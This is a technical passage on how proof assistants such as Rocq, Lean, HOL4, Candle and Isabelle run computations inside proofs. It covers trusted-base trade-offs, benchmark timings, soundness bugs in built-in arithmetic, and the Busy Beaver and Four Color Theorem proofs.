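Nothing in this process produces a chain of inferences. The soundness proof instead establishes that for every theorem the function can return, a derivation by the ordinary rules exists. Abrahamsson and Myreen compared the new function with the rewriters of the other HOL systems:

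| Program | Candle | HOL4 | HOL Light | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorial of 1,024 | under 1 millisecond | 127 seconds | 17.6 seconds | 2,451 seconds |
| Primes up to 2,048 | 9 milliseconds | 24.2 seconds | 83.4 seconds | 132 seconds |
| Reversing a list of 2,048 numbers 1,000 times | 0.1 seconds | 9.5 seconds | 4,203 seconds | 791 seconds |
| 1,000 steps of the Game of Life | 8.0 seconds | 568 seconds | 14,623 seconds | 1,466 seconds |

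Candle was 71 times as fast as HOL4 on the Game of Life and about 2,700 times as fast on the primes. Much of the larger speedup comes from built-in integers, since finding primes is mostly division. The Game of Life and the list reversal involve little arithmetic, so they are better measures of the speedup from the interpreter itself.

Candle's evaluator is more limited than Rocq's engines. It works only with numbers and pairs, and a program cannot pass one function to another. When Abrahamsson and colleagues brought the evaluator to HOL4, they also wrote a tool that translates ordinary HOL4 definitions into this restricted form. The tool runs outside the kernel and proves each translation correct, so nobody has to trust it. But the evaluator becomes part of HOL4's trusted base. It was rewritten in a different programming language with minor changes, and the soundness proof does not cover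 the rewritten version.

The most demanding test was CakeML, a programming language whose compiler is verified in HOL4. Part of that verification is running the compiler on itself inside the logic. One such run took about 14.5 hours with Eval and takes about 45 minutes with the new function. The time to run CakeML's type inferencer, which works out the types in other programs, fell from about two hours to less than a second. That figure excludes the translation tool's work on the type inferencer, which takes up to two minutes, and the team's work to rewrite one of the inferencer's algorithms in a form the tool could handle. A full round of CakeML's tests used to take two and a half days and now takes less than a day, even though the team has added another type of processor to the tests.

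### Compiled results as axioms

Lean's kernel can evaluate programs, but it isn't built for heavy computation. Mario Carneiro, who wrote the independent checker Lean4Lean, said in the online discussion *Trusting native_decide* (Voss, 2025) that the kernel's algorithm is "not really optimized at all". Lean's native_decide tactic bypasses the kernel. It takes a statement that a program can decide, compiles the program to machine code and runs it. If the program returns "true", Lean accepts the statement.

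Until 2026, the stored proof used a general axiom, ofReduceBool, and when the kernel reached it, it called the compiler and evaluated the program. According to Lean's release notes (2026), this changed with version 4.29 in March. The tactic now runs the program itself and adds an axiom for that one computation, stating that the program returns "true". The kernel treats this axiom like any other and never calls the compiler.

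The change is most visible in the command that lists the axioms behind a theorem. *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) shows this list before and after the change for a small example that uses bv_decide, a related tactic that relies on the same mechanism. The old list had Lean's three standard axioms plus ofReduceBool and a general entry called trustCompiler. The new list replaces those last two with a single entry named after the theorem and the tactic, and clicking that entry leads to the line that created it.

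This gives readers an exact list of the native computations to examine or repeat by other means, but it doesn't make those computations more likely to be right. If the compiled program wrongly returns "true", the new axiom is false, and every statement may then follow from it. An independent checker without a Lean compiler can still check the rest of the proof, treating the computed equations as assumptions.

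Mathlib does not allow native_decide because the tactic can accept a false theorem even if the kernel and the compiler both work as intended. Lean lets programmers attach a faster implementation, often written in C, to a function without proving that it matches the original definition. The kernel uses the definition, while compiled code runs the replacement, so native_decide can prove a false statement if the two give different results.

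Some of the replacements in Lean's core are inconsistent with its logic. Carneiro called the compiler "unsound by design", and when Voss asked whether the replacements were consistent with the logic, Carneiro answered that they definitely were not. One mismatch involves input and output. Lean's logic describes a program that reads or writes files as a function of the state of the world, so a proof can reuse an old state as if later reads and writes had not happened. The compiled program ignores the state it is given and uses the current one.

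Carneiro suggested banning these replacements or allowing only those on an approved list, and tracking which ones a proof uses. Proving a false statement would then require a bug in the compiler itself, which would remain unverified.

Isabelle's code generator, by Florian Haftmann and Tobias Nipkow, works in a similar way. It takes an expression with no unknowns, together with theorems that define the functions in it, and produces a program in ML, Haskell or Scala. Isabelle can run the ML version and accept the answer as a theorem, as it did in Chaieb and Nipkow's tests. For expressions that contain unknowns, Isabelle has a second method that generates a special-purpose interpreter in ML. Both methods bypass the kernel, so their users have to trust the translation, the compiler and the language's runtime, none of which has been verified for this purpose. Abrahamsson and colleagues therefore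 left both methods out of their benchmarks, and the Isabelle column in the table above shows only Isabelle's slow, fully checked method.

The logic of ACL2, a prover descended from NQTHM, describes part of Common Lisp, so some of its expressions are already programs that a Lisp compiler can run at full speed. According to Abrahamsson and colleagues, no verified Lisp compiler can run ACL2, and almost the whole prover is part of its trusted base.

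### The fifth Busy Beaver value

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. S(n) is the largest number of steps that a machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting, when started on a blank tape. No algorithm can compute S(n) for every n, and until recently mathematicians knew only the first four values. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves in Coq that S(5) = 47,176,870.

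In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that runs for this many steps. The difficulty was proving that every other five-state machine either halts no later or never halts. There are more than 16 trillion such machines, but the Coq proof fills in a machine's rules only when a run reaches them. This avoids separately checking machines that differ only in rules they never use, and leaves 181,385,789 to check.

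The proof passes each machine to a series of programs called deciders, which try to establish whether it halts. This is computational reflection on a very large scale. A configuration is the tape's contents together with the machine's position and state. Most deciders look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, that no step leads out of, and in which the machine never halts. A machine with such a set runs forever. None of the deciders worked on thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs, one of them almost 7,000 lines long.

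The check took about 13 hours on a laptop, an average of nearly 3,900 machines a second. With native_compute and the work divided among 13 cores, it took about 45 minutes, which is 17 times as fast. If the longer run used a single core, dividing the work could alone have made the check up to 13 times as fast, so native compilation may have made a fairly small difference.

Using a fast evaluator meant trusting more code than a minimal kernel contains, but the realistic alternative, relying on programs that people had to check themselves, was worse. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev published a program that he claimed settled all but 43 of the five-state machines, but its roughly 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal were hard for others to check. The Busy Beaver collaboration required a second person to reproduce every program independently and the author to supply a written proof of correctness, until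 the Coq proof made both requirements obsolete in 2024.

### The Lorenz attractor

The Lorenz attractor, one of the best-known examples of chaos, is a butterfly-shaped set traced by the solutions of three differential equations. Warwick Tucker proved that the equations behave chaotically. His proof depends on a program that calculates solutions with guaranteed error bounds, so a mistake in the program could invalidate it.

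*A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor* (Immler, 2018) describes a long project to verify such a program in Isabelle/HOL and repeat Tucker's calculations with it. The solver follows a small region that is certain to contain the true solution, rather than the single approximate solution that ordinary numerical software follows, and enlarges this region at each step to allow for rounding and approximation errors. It also computes where solutions cross a chosen plane and how quickly neighbouring solutions move apart, both of which are needed for Tucker's argument.

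Immler ran the solver with Isabelle's code generator. Isabelle's kernel checked the theorem that the solver's bounds are correct, but the Lorenz calculation itself relies on the generated ML code and its compiler. Rewriting by inference would have avoided relying on either, but at the speeds in the table above, it would be too slow for a calculation that takes hours in compiled code.

The running time is less certain than for the Busy Beaver proof. In February 2024, Immler enabled the longest of these calculations in the Archive of Formal Proofs, Isabelle's public collection of checked work. Developers discussed it afterwards in *AFP* (Makarius, 2024). Fabian Huch had heard that the calculation took about six hours but noted that this did not seem to fit other results, and Makarius asked which hardware the figure referred to.

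### The engines compared

The speeds below come from different computers and different years, so they are comparable only where two rows name the same test.

| Engine | Code added to the trusted base | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in HOL provers | Almost none; HOL4's kernel has some changes for speed | Game of Life, 1,000 steps: 568 seconds in HOL4, 1,466 in Isabelle, 14,623 in HOL Light |
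| Lazy conversion in Rocq | An evaluator and a comparison procedure in the kernel | Four Color graphs of perimeter 13: 680 seconds |
| Compute function in Candle and HOL4 | An interpreter, proved sound in Candle and copied without a proof of its own into HOL4 | Game of Life, 1,000 steps: 8 seconds in Candle |
| Bytecode machine in Rocq | A bytecode compiler, a readback procedure and a virtual machine in C | Four Color graphs of perimeter 13: 14.8 seconds; main Four Color computation: 3 hours 7 minutes |
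| native_compute in Rocq | A translator and the whole OCaml compiler | Main Four Color computation: 35 minutes |
| Isabelle's code generator | A translator, an ML compiler and its runtime | 63 to 133 times as fast as inference in Chaieb and Nipkow's tests |
| native_decide in Lean | The Lean compiler, its runtime and every unproved replacement that the program uses | Runs as machine code; not included in these benchmarks |

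## Built-in arithmetic the checker takes on trust

Even a fast evaluator is slow at arithmetic if every number is written as a chain of S's, so several kernels have arithmetic built in. They pass sums and products of known numbers to an ordinary software library or to the processor. Anyone who relies on the proof then has to trust that the answers match the logic's own definitions.

### What one multiplication costs

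When numbers are chains of S's, a notation called unary, two equations define multiplication:

- 0 × m = 0
- S(n) × m = m + (n × m)

To multiply 1,000 by 1,000, an evaluator uses the second equation 1,000 times and the first once. Each use of the second equation also requires adding 1,000 to another number, which takes 1,001 steps. The total is 1,002,001 steps, and the answer is a chain of a million S's.

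In binary, 1,000 is 1111101000. The evaluator works through these ten digits, doubling a running total at each digit and adding 1,000 wherever the digit is 1.

| Method | Steps for 1,000 × 1,000 | Steps for 1,000,000 × 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unary | 1,002,001 | about 1 trillion |
| Binary | fewer than 100 | fewer than 300 |
| Processor | 1 multiplication instruction | 1 multiplication instruction |

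Binary notation provides most of the saving without adding anything to the trusted base, because users can define binary numbers inside the logic and prove that they behave like unary ones. Coq gained unary numbers in 1989 and binary ones in 1994, according to a timeline in *Hardware floating-point computations in Coq* (Bertholon, Martin-Dorel and colleagues, 2023). Built-in arithmetic removes the remaining overhead, which arises because the evaluator must take apart and rebuild a data structure in memory at each binary step, and this uses many processor instructions.

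### Whole numbers in Lean's kernel

Lean defines natural numbers in unary, but its kernel stores a known number such as 1,000 compactly, as a literal. To evaluate a product, the kernel first simplifies the two inputs. If both are then literals, it calls a library for large whole numbers, usually GMP, which is written in C and widely used elsewhere. If either input is unknown, the kernel uses the unary definition.

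In the online discussion *Way to turn off integer optimisations?* (Mr Proof, 2025), Robin Arnez listed the only fifteen functions that the kernel treats this way, including addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers, greatest common divisors, comparisons and operations on binary digits. Looking up an array entry, for example, is not on the list. It takes one step in compiled Lean code, but in the kernel the time grows with the length of the array.

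The shortcut applies only to Lean's own natural number type. Carneiro said in Voss's discussion that an identical copy of the type under another name would be "extremely slow", because the kernel would calculate with it in unary.

The added assumption is that GMP and the kernel code that calls it always give the same answer as Lean's definition for each of the fifteen functions. The kernel code must also be correct because it has to handle cases where GMP differs from Lean's logic. In Lean, 3 − 5 and 3 ÷ 0 are both 0, whereas GMP subtracts to get −2 and cannot divide by zero. Lean's list of the axioms behind a theorem does not include this assumption. When a participant asked whether "GMP is correct" was in effect an axiom of Lean, Henrik Böving, who works on Lean, replied that a flaw in GMP might let someone prove a false statement in the official kernel.

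### Machine integers in Rocq

Rocq's kernel uses the processor's own integers, which have a fixed size. Armand, Grégoire and colleagues (2010) describe an early version in *Extending Coq with Imperative Features and its Application to SAT Verification*. They defined an integer in Coq as a group of 31 binary digits. They defined addition as converting two of these integers to ordinary binary numbers, adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 2³¹.

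Coq's logic did not change, but its bytecode machine now stored each of these integers as one machine word. When it reached an addition, it checked whether both inputs were machine words. If they were, the processor added them; otherwise, the bytecode machine used the definition of addition. Results stayed in machine form between operations, so a long calculation did not keep converting them back and forth.

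Armand and colleagues decided against making the integers part of the logic, partly because a larger theory would go against de Bruijn's principle. The drawback was that the compact integers existed only while the bytecode machine was running, so a stored proof still contained every digit as a separate object. Their theorem about the modified evaluator assumes that every processor operation agrees with its Coq definition.

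In version 8.10, Coq replaced this design with 63-bit integers that the kernel itself stores and all the evaluators can use. Axioms now describe the operations, which no longer have definitions in the logic. The command Print Assumptions lists which of these a theorem uses. For a proof that 1 − 1 = 0, the Rocq manual shows three entries: the subtraction operation, the equality test, and an axiom stating that numbers that pass the test are equal.

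Melquiond describes the built-in types as a conservative extension of Rocq's theory, meaning that they add no new theorems about anything already in it. This claim concerns the axioms and does not cover errors in the code or hardware that carries out the operations.

For numbers longer than 63 bits, Rocq has a library called Bignums, which represents large integers as trees with machine integers at the leaves. Its algorithms for long multiplication and division are ordinary Rocq programs with correctness proofs, so users have to trust only the operations on single words and pairs of words. Lean's users also have to trust GMP's long multiplication and division.

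### Persistent arrays

Programs often need to look up an entry in a large table. In most programming languages, changing an array entry overwrites the old value, but this can't be allowed in a logic, because a proof may still refer to the old array. Armand and colleagues therefore defined an array as a plain list, where reaching the thousandth entry means passing the 999 before it, and then gave the bytecode machine a faster implementation of the same operations.

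Suppose t is the array [5, 9, 1], and a program changes the middle entry to 7 to make a new array, u. The machine overwrites the array in memory so that it becomes u, and replaces t with a note that t is the same as u but with 9 in the middle. Reading the newest version takes one step, but reading an old version can mean following a long chain of notes.

The current version of Rocq describes arrays with axioms. Under these axioms, after a program writes a value at position i, reading position i returns that value, and reading any other position returns what was there before. Rocq assumes that the code that keeps track of the notes always obeys these rules.

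Armand and colleagues tested the arrays on the Mini-Rubik, a 2 × 2 × 2 version of Rubik's cube with 3,674,160 configurations. Their Coq program starts from the solved cube and repeatedly marks every configuration that is one more move away, until none are left. This proves that eleven moves are enough to solve the cube from any configuration. An earlier version of the proof, with machine integers but slower arrays, took 4 minutes to check. The new arrays cut this to 10 seconds. The program suits this kind of array because it reads entries nine times as often as it changes them.

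Armand and colleagues also wrote a Coq program to check the output of zChaff, a program that solves logic puzzles with thousands of true-or-false variables. The Coq program was roughly ten times slower than zVerify, zChaff's own checker written in C. But on the hardest problem, zVerify and a similar checker in Isabelle ran out of memory, while Coq finished in about 18 minutes. Coq spent more than six of those minutes type-checking zChaff's output, which had to be part of the stored proof. Armand and colleagues thought the larger trusted base was a good compromise for this gain, since they had changed only the bytecode machine and its compiler.

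### Floating-point numbers

Scientific software mostly uses floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of significant digits. With four digits, 123.4 + 0.5678 comes to 124.0 instead of 123.9678. The usual format, binary64, keeps 53 binary digits, and the IEEE 754 standard specifies how each operation must round.

Rounded arithmetic can prove exact theorems if the total error has a proven limit. *Primitive Floats in Coq* (Bertholon, Martin-Dorel and Roux, 2019) uses the example of proving that a symmetric matrix A is positive definite, which means that xᵀAx is greater than 0 for every nonzero vector x. The Cholesky algorithm looks for a matrix R such that A = RᵀR. If one exists, xᵀAx is the square of the length of Rx, so it cannot be negative. In floating point, RᵀR is only roughly equal to A. But an existing Coq theorem shows that if the rounded algorithm succeeds on A with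 a certain tiny number subtracted from each diagonal entry, then A is positive definite.

Coq previously had to imitate floating-point numbers with pairs of integers, which was about a thousand times slower than an equivalent OCaml program. Bertholon, Martin-Dorel and Roux connected Coq to the processor's floating-point operations instead. They took a 398-line description of correct behaviour mostly from Flocq, an established Coq library, and added an axiom for each of fifteen operations, stating that its result matches the description. The extension also needed about 1,800 lines of OCaml and C. These are their timings for a 400-by-400 matrix:

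| Evaluator | Imitated floats | Hardware floats | Speedup of whole proof | Speedup of one addition | Speedup of one multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytecode | 70.2 seconds | 3.18 seconds | 22 times | 174 times | 274 times |
| Native code | 13.6 seconds | 1.12 seconds | 12 times | 28 times | 45 times |

The whole proof gained less than the individual operations because the program stored its matrices as lists, and once the arithmetic was fast, most of the time went on working through them. Measurements from 2023 by Bertholon and colleagues again gave a 22-fold speedup for the whole proof in bytecode. *Enabling Floating-Point Arithmetic in the Coq Proof Assistant* (Martin-Dorel, Melquiond and Roux, 2023) reports at least a tenfold speedup in two libraries that rely on numerical calculation.

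Hardware floats also made some proofs fail. One of the libraries, CoqInterval, calculates an upper and a lower limit for each quantity. With hardware floats, it widens these limits slightly at every step to allow for rounding, and in 4 of 101 test proofs the limits became too wide to prove the result. These failures don't affect soundness, and the user only has to rerun the proof with the slower arithmetic.

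The danger is that some details of IEEE 754 conflict with logic. The standard has two zeros, +0 and −0, and treats them as equal. But 1 ÷ (+0) is +∞ and 1 ÷ (−0) is −∞, so Coq treats the zeros as different values. If it treated them as equal, it could prove that +∞ = −∞. The standard also has many versions of "not a number", the result of calculations such as 0 ÷ 0, and different processors can return different versions. Coq treats them all as one value, because otherwise it could prove contradictory theorems on different computers.

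### Faults caused by built-in arithmetic

Carneiro said in May 2025 that the list of built-in functions in Lean's kernel had been growing steadily, and that this had introduced two soundness bugs, which let a checker accept a false statement.

In January 2026, James Hanson described a different kind of problem in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026). Hanson used Lean's unsafe programming features to put a malformed object in memory where the kernel expected a natural number. The kernel's fast comparison code then returned contradictory results about the object's size, and Hanson used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's list of the axioms used in the proof contained only one, which was a standard axiom.

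Two tools for rechecking Lean proofs, lean4checker and SafeVerify, also accepted the proof because they load Lean's compiled files and so received the same malformed object. Comparator rejected the proof because it first writes proofs out as text and reads them back, which turned the object into an ordinary number for which the proof no longer worked.

Hanson was not sure this counted as a soundness bug, because it depended on deliberately feeding the kernel bad data. Böving called the natural numbers a "red herring" and argued that other malformed objects could almost certainly fool the kernel too. He is probably right about the general weakness, but built-in arithmetic made this attack easy. SafeVerify's developer released a fix within hours.

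Rocq's developers keep a public record of serious faults. The version for Coq 8.20, Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, has eleven entries about errors in machine integers, floats or arrays. One of the eleven never reached a release. These are seven of the others:

| Fault | Coq versions | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results when multiplying large machine integers on 32-bit computers | 8.10.0 to 8.10.2 | All three evaluators |
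| Wrong results when shifting digits by large amounts | 8.10 to 8.19 | Bytecode machine |
| Wrong axiom for "less than or equal to" on floats | 8.11.0 to 8.11.2 | Axiom |
| Positive and negative swapped in the description of floats | 8.11.0 to 8.15.1 | Description used by an axiom |
| Functions misread as floating-point numbers | 8.11.0 to 8.17.1 | Native code |
| Memory corruption during floating-point operations | 8.13.0 | Bytecode machine |
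| Comparison of the wrong versions of arrays | 8.13 to 8.16.0 | All three evaluators and the separate checker |

The swapped signs were a small slip, but they created a contradiction. The processor correctly classed a positive number as positive, while the axiom implied that it was negative, so anyone who used both results could prove any statement. In 2019, Bertholon, Martin-Dorel and Roux had named a faulty description as one of the main risks, and they hoped to reduce that risk by copying most of theirs from Flocq.

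### Safeguards and their limits

Checking a proof with a second kernel works best when the two kernels share no arithmetic code. Böving pointed out that the independent checker nanoda uses a number library written entirely in Rust, so an error in GMP would lead both kernels to accept a false proof only if the Rust library had the same error. Lean4Lean offers less protection because, as Arnez showed, it has the same arithmetic shortcuts and uses Lean's own library to calculate them. One participant in the discussion had mistakenly recommended it as a checker without built-in arithmetic.

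Comparing Rocq's evaluators with one another is an even weaker check, because they can share a fault. The multiplication fault came from code that imitated 63-bit arithmetic on 32-bit computers. In the forum post *Old Critical Bug described as affecting virtual machine*, a user reproduced it by multiplying 2³² by 2³¹. The answer should have been 2⁶³, but Coq's ordinary evaluator and its bytecode machine both gave 2⁶⁴.

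Rocq's separate checker, coqchk, contains neither the bytecode machine nor native compilation, so most of the eleven faults did not affect it. But it is slower, because it has to use lazy conversion for calculations that the user ran on a faster engine. It also does not protect against a false axiom, which it accepts like any other axiom.

Proving the arithmetic correct would be a stronger safeguard. Bignums does this for long numbers, but it assumes that the operations on machine words are right. For floating-point hardware, Bertholon, Martin-Dorel and Roux suggest intensive automatic testing against the description. Testing every case is impractical, because even a one-input operation such as square root has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion a second.

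Mr Proof originally asked whether Lean users could work with fast arithmetic every day and turn it off for a final check. People who replied suggested other checkers instead of a switch. A switch alone would be of little use, because the kernel would go back to unary arithmetic. A practical slow mode would need its own binary arithmetic, with a proof that it agrees with the unary definitions.

Coq's 2010 design would have suited such a check better, because every machine operation also had a definition that the kernel could run, though slowly. The current design lists for users the operations they are trusting, but the kernel has no definitions to run instead of those operations.

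## The Four Color Theorem: a large case analysis run inside the kernel

The Four Color Theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Each region must be in one piece, and two regions count as neighbours only if they touch at a point that no third region also touches. Francis Guthrie conjectured the theorem in 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They used computer programs to check a billion cases, by Gonthier's estimate. Their proof also included about 10,000 cases checked by hand, and readers later found several small errors in these.

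In *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1994), Robertson, Sanders and colleagues explain that they tried to read Appel and Haken's proof, soon gave up and worked out a simpler one. They used C programs for both of its large case analyses. Gašper Fijavž, a student of one of their referees, repeated both with his own Pascal programs and found no discrepancies. This was good evidence, but not proof, that the programs were right, and readers still had to check whether the programs matched the mathematical argument around them. In *Formal Proof—The Four-Color Theorem* (2008), Gonthier describes how he set out in 2000 to verify part of the C code, mainly to test Coq's speed, and ended up proving the whole theorem in 2005.

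### The plan of the proof

The proof only needs to consider maps in which exactly three borders meet at every corner. Covering each corner of a map with a small extra region produces such a map, and deleting the extra regions from a colouring of the new map gives a colouring of the old one. If some maps of this kind needed five colours, we could choose one with as few regions as possible, and four colours would be enough for every smaller map.

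If a map has F regions, they have an average of 6 − 12/F sides, so at least one region has five sides or fewer. In 1879 Alfred Kempe tried to finish the proof by erasing one or two sides of this region, colouring the smaller map and putting the sides back. If the region has two, three or four sides, there is always a colour left for it. For a pentagon, Kempe tried to free a colour by swapping two colours in part of the map, but one swap can spoil the next. Nobody spotted the error for ten years, and fixing it took almost a century.

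The correct proof looks at larger pieces of the map. A configuration is a connected group of regions, called the kernel of the configuration, surrounded by a ring of other regions. Robertson and colleagues listed 633 configurations and proved two things about them:

- **Reducibility:** a smallest counterexample cannot contain any configuration on the list.
- **Unavoidability:** a smallest counterexample must contain at least one of them.

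These contradict each other, so there is no counterexample. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) has since proved a stronger version of unavoidability, which gives a much faster way to find a four-colouring.

### Checking that a configuration is reducible

Suppose a smallest counterexample contains one of the configurations, and call the rest of the map the remainder. Each configuration has a contract, a set of one to four borders to erase. Erasing them from the counterexample gives a smaller map, which has a four-colouring. That colouring works for the remainder but may not fit the original configuration. The check has to show that colour swaps in the remainder can always make it fit, whatever the remainder looks like.

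Gonthier's program colours borders instead of regions, an idea that P. G. Tait published in 1880. The four region colours are the binary numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11. A border's colour has a 1 in each position where the colours of its two regions differ and a 0 where they agree. For example, the border between regions coloured 01 and 11 gets 10, which is 2. Neighbouring regions have different colours, so no border gets 0, and the three borders at each corner get 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The cut crosses one border for each region in the ring. A list of these borders' colours, such as 1211232, is a ring colouring.

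If we ignore every border of colour 1 in the remainder, each corner keeps two of its three borders, so the remaining borders form closed loops and separate paths. Each path, called a Kempe chain, starts and ends at the cut and alternates between colours 2 and 3. Swapping 2 and 3 along any chain gives another valid colouring.

Chains cannot cross on a flat map, so their ends pair up like brackets. Going around the cut, the program can describe the chains by writing one symbol for each border:

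- – if the border has colour 1
- ( if a chain starts there
- )₀ if a chain ends there with the colour it started with
- )₁ if a chain ends there with the other colour

Gonthier calls the result a chromogram. In one of his examples, – ( – –₁ )₀, one chain links the second and seventh borders, which have the same colour, and another links the fifth and sixth, which have different colours. Exactly four ring colourings fit this pattern: 1211232, 1211322, 1311233 and 1311323. If the chains in the remainder have this pattern, swaps can turn any of the four into any other.

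A ring colouring is suitable if swaps and renaming of the colours can turn it into one that fits the configuration. The program starts with the ring colourings that already fit. It also keeps a set of colourings that it has not yet found to be suitable, and a set of chromograms that do not fit any suitable colouring found so far. Both sets start full, and the program shrinks them by repeating three steps:

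1. Remove every chromogram that fits a newly found suitable colouring.
2. Remove every colouring that no longer fits any chromogram in the set. Whatever pattern the chains have, swaps can now turn this colouring into a suitable one.
3. Treat the colourings just removed as suitable, along with the versions that rename colours 1, 2 and 3 as 2, 3 and 1, or as 3, 1 and 2. Return to step 1, or stop if step 2 removed nothing.

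Finally, the program checks whether any remaining colouring is a ring colouring of the map with the contract's borders erased. If none is, the configuration is reducible. The four-colouring of the smaller map must then give a ring colouring that swaps can make fit the configuration, so the supposed counterexample has a four-colouring. For many configurations, no colourings remain to check.

The largest rings on the list have 14 regions. A ring of this size has about 300,000 colourings, a million chromograms and 20 million pairs in which the colouring fits the chromogram. The list has 137 configurations with rings of this size, so these alone involve about 2.7 billion pairs. The program visits each pair at most twice.

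### From a program's answer to a proof

The Coq program that carries out this check is called check_reducible. It takes a description of a configuration, cf, and returns true or false. A separate definition, cfreducible, expresses in mathematical terms what it means for the configuration to be reducible. Gonthier connected the two with a theorem called check_reducible_valid:

*For every cf, if check_reducible(cf) = true, then cfreducible(cf).*

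This is computational reflection, as in the proof that 2048 is even, but with a much larger program. The lemma cfred232 applies the theorem to a configuration with a ring of 14 regions. Shortened, the 2008 version looks like this:

```
Lemma cfred232 : cfreducible (Config 11 33 37 H 2 H ...).
Proof.
apply check_reducible_valid.
vm_compute; reflexivity.
Qed.
```

The text after "Config" specifies the configuration. The numbers 11, 33 and 37 identify the borders in the contract. The rest, read from right to left, builds the map from a single border. Y adds a corner, H adds a linked pair of corners, and each number moves the point where the next step happens. In the proof, "apply" uses the theorem, "vm_compute" runs the program on Coq's bytecode machine, and "reflexivity" proves "true = true".

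The original version of this lemma is the two-step proof that took Coq an hour to check. Coq 7.3.1, the version Gonthier used, did not yet have the bytecode machine. If each of the 137 largest configurations had taken this long, checking them would have taken almost six days. The whole proof took three days, so this must have been one of the slower configurations.

A mistake in a recipe cannot make the theorem false. Gonthier proved that the program's calculations agree with the map the recipe builds. A mistyped recipe would therefore describe a different configuration, and the check would either fail or correctly prove that configuration reducible.

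Gonthier finished the reducibility part in a few months of part-time work. The theory of flat maps took a few years, because mathematicians usually rely on pictures for facts that he had to prove in Coq. He represented a map as a hypermap, a finite set of points with three functions that take each point to the next one around an edge, a corner and a region, respectively.

### Showing that a configuration must appear

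The unavoidability proof uses discharging, a method Heinrich Heesch published in 1969. Each region starts with a score equal to its number of sides, and 32 rules then move fractions of a side between neighbouring regions. For example, one rule gives a pentagon one fifth of a side from each neighbour with more than five sides, so a pentagon with no pentagons next to it ends up with exactly 6. The rules do not change the total, so the average stays below 6 and at least one region must end up below 6. The proof shows that the kernel of one of the 633 configurations always lies within two steps of such a region.

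To prove this, the search examines a central region, called the hub, and the two layers of regions around it. These layers have a simple shape because, in a smallest counterexample, a ring of five or fewer regions can enclose at most a single pentagon, a result George Birkhoff published in 1913. Hubs with 12 or more sides need no search because the rules never move more than half a side between two regions, which leaves such a hub with a score of at least 6.

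For smaller hubs, the search works with descriptions called parts. A part gives a range for the number of sides of each region around the hub, such as "exactly 5" or "at least 6". Only 15 ranges are needed, because the search never has to distinguish between surrounding regions with nine or more sides. The search splits each part into narrower cases until one of the following is true:

- The hub's final score is at least 6.
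- The part contains one of the 633 configurations.
- The part is a rotation or mirror image of an earlier case.

To test whether a part contains a configuration, Gonthier's program uses a quiz, a pair of trees that describes a walk through the configuration's kernel. At each corner, the walk turns left or right and the program checks the number of sides of a region. The program then follows the same walk through the part. Gonthier proved that if all the numbers agree, the whole configuration occurs in the map. The C code had to check each match again, and the argument behind it relied on a "folklore" theorem that Gonthier's method did not need. Robertson and colleagues left out the proof of that theorem as straightforward but lengthy.

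Robertson and colleagues wrote out the case splits for hubs with 7 to 11 sides in about 13,000 lines that a computer could read. Gonthier kept their approach but divided the work between reflection and an explicit proof script:

| Task | Method in Coq |
|---|---|
| Checking that the 633 configurations are reducible | Reflection |
| Proving Birkhoff's result about small rings | Reflection, using a variant of the reducibility program |
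| Testing parts for configurations, hub scores and symmetry | Reflection |
| Splitting parts into cases, for hubs with 7 to 11 sides | Script adapted from Robertson and colleagues |
| Splitting parts into cases, for hubs with 5 or 6 sides | Gonthier's own script, replacing an argument by hand |

Coq could already manage case splits, so Gonthier saw no reason to write another program for them inside the logic. A script also let him step through the search and find mistakes in the programs, whose errors included off-by-one numbers, misspelled constants and wrongly copied discharge rules.

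These errors could not have led to a false theorem. Gonthier had proved that the programs were right whenever they returned "true", so an error could only make them wrongly return "false". Even the discharge rules did not have to be correct. They move fractions of a side between regions, which never changes the average, so a bad rule could only make the search fail.

### Three days, then 23 minutes

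In the 1990s, the C programs took about 3 hours to check reducibility and 20 minutes to check unavoidability on a Sun Sparc 20 workstation. About ten years later, Coq took three days to check its proof, roughly 20 times as long despite a decade of progress in hardware. The comparison is not exact because Coq also checked the mathematics around the programs.

Part of the difficulty was that Coq had no arrays at the time. Gonthier had to replace several of the methods in the C programs:

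| Task | C programs | Coq |
|---|---|---|
| Storing colourings and chain patterns | Arrays | Decision diagrams |
| Describing a configuration | A list of neighbours for each region | A recipe for building the map |
| Finding a configuration | An array that records the partial match | A quiz |
| Moving around a part | Array positions | A list split at the current position, called a zipper |

A decision diagram is a tree in which each path represents one item in the set. The tree for ring colourings has three branches at each level, one for each possible colour of the next border. Each path ends with the number of chromograms in the other set that still fit the colouring. The program lowers this number as it removes chromograms, and removes the colouring when the number reaches zero. The full starting sets are very regular, so many identical branches can share one copy in memory. This is one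 reason Gonthier used sets that shrink instead of sets that grow.

These more sophisticated methods made up for some of Coq's slowness. Robertson and colleagues had kept their C programs simple so that other people could review them. Gonthier's programs did not have to be simple, because Coq checked his proof that they were correct.

Faster evaluators later removed most of the delay. By 2008 the reducibility lemmas ran on the bytecode machine, and in 2011 native compilation cut the main computation to 35 minutes. Gonthier's command language had tied the original script to Coq 7.3.1, but the current version, rocq-community's *The Four Color Theorem*, is based on the general Mathematical Components library. Rocq Prover's *package coq-fourcolor* (2026) lists a release from July 2026.

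Rocq's developers now use the proof as a benchmark. ppedrot's *[experiment] Convert stack in the right order except for application nodes* (2026) reports a May 2026 test that built the whole proof in 1,355 seconds of processor time (about 23 minutes), using about 1 gigabyte of memory. This is about 190 times as fast as the original three days, because of both faster computers and better software.

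That test was run to try out a change to the order in which the kernel compares parts of two expressions. With the change, the build took 143 seconds longer, and six lines of the proof accounted for about 129 of those seconds. Each of those lines went from less than a hundredth of a second to between 6 and 36 seconds. Changing the comparison order can make ordinary steps thousands of times slower, even in a proof known for its huge computation.

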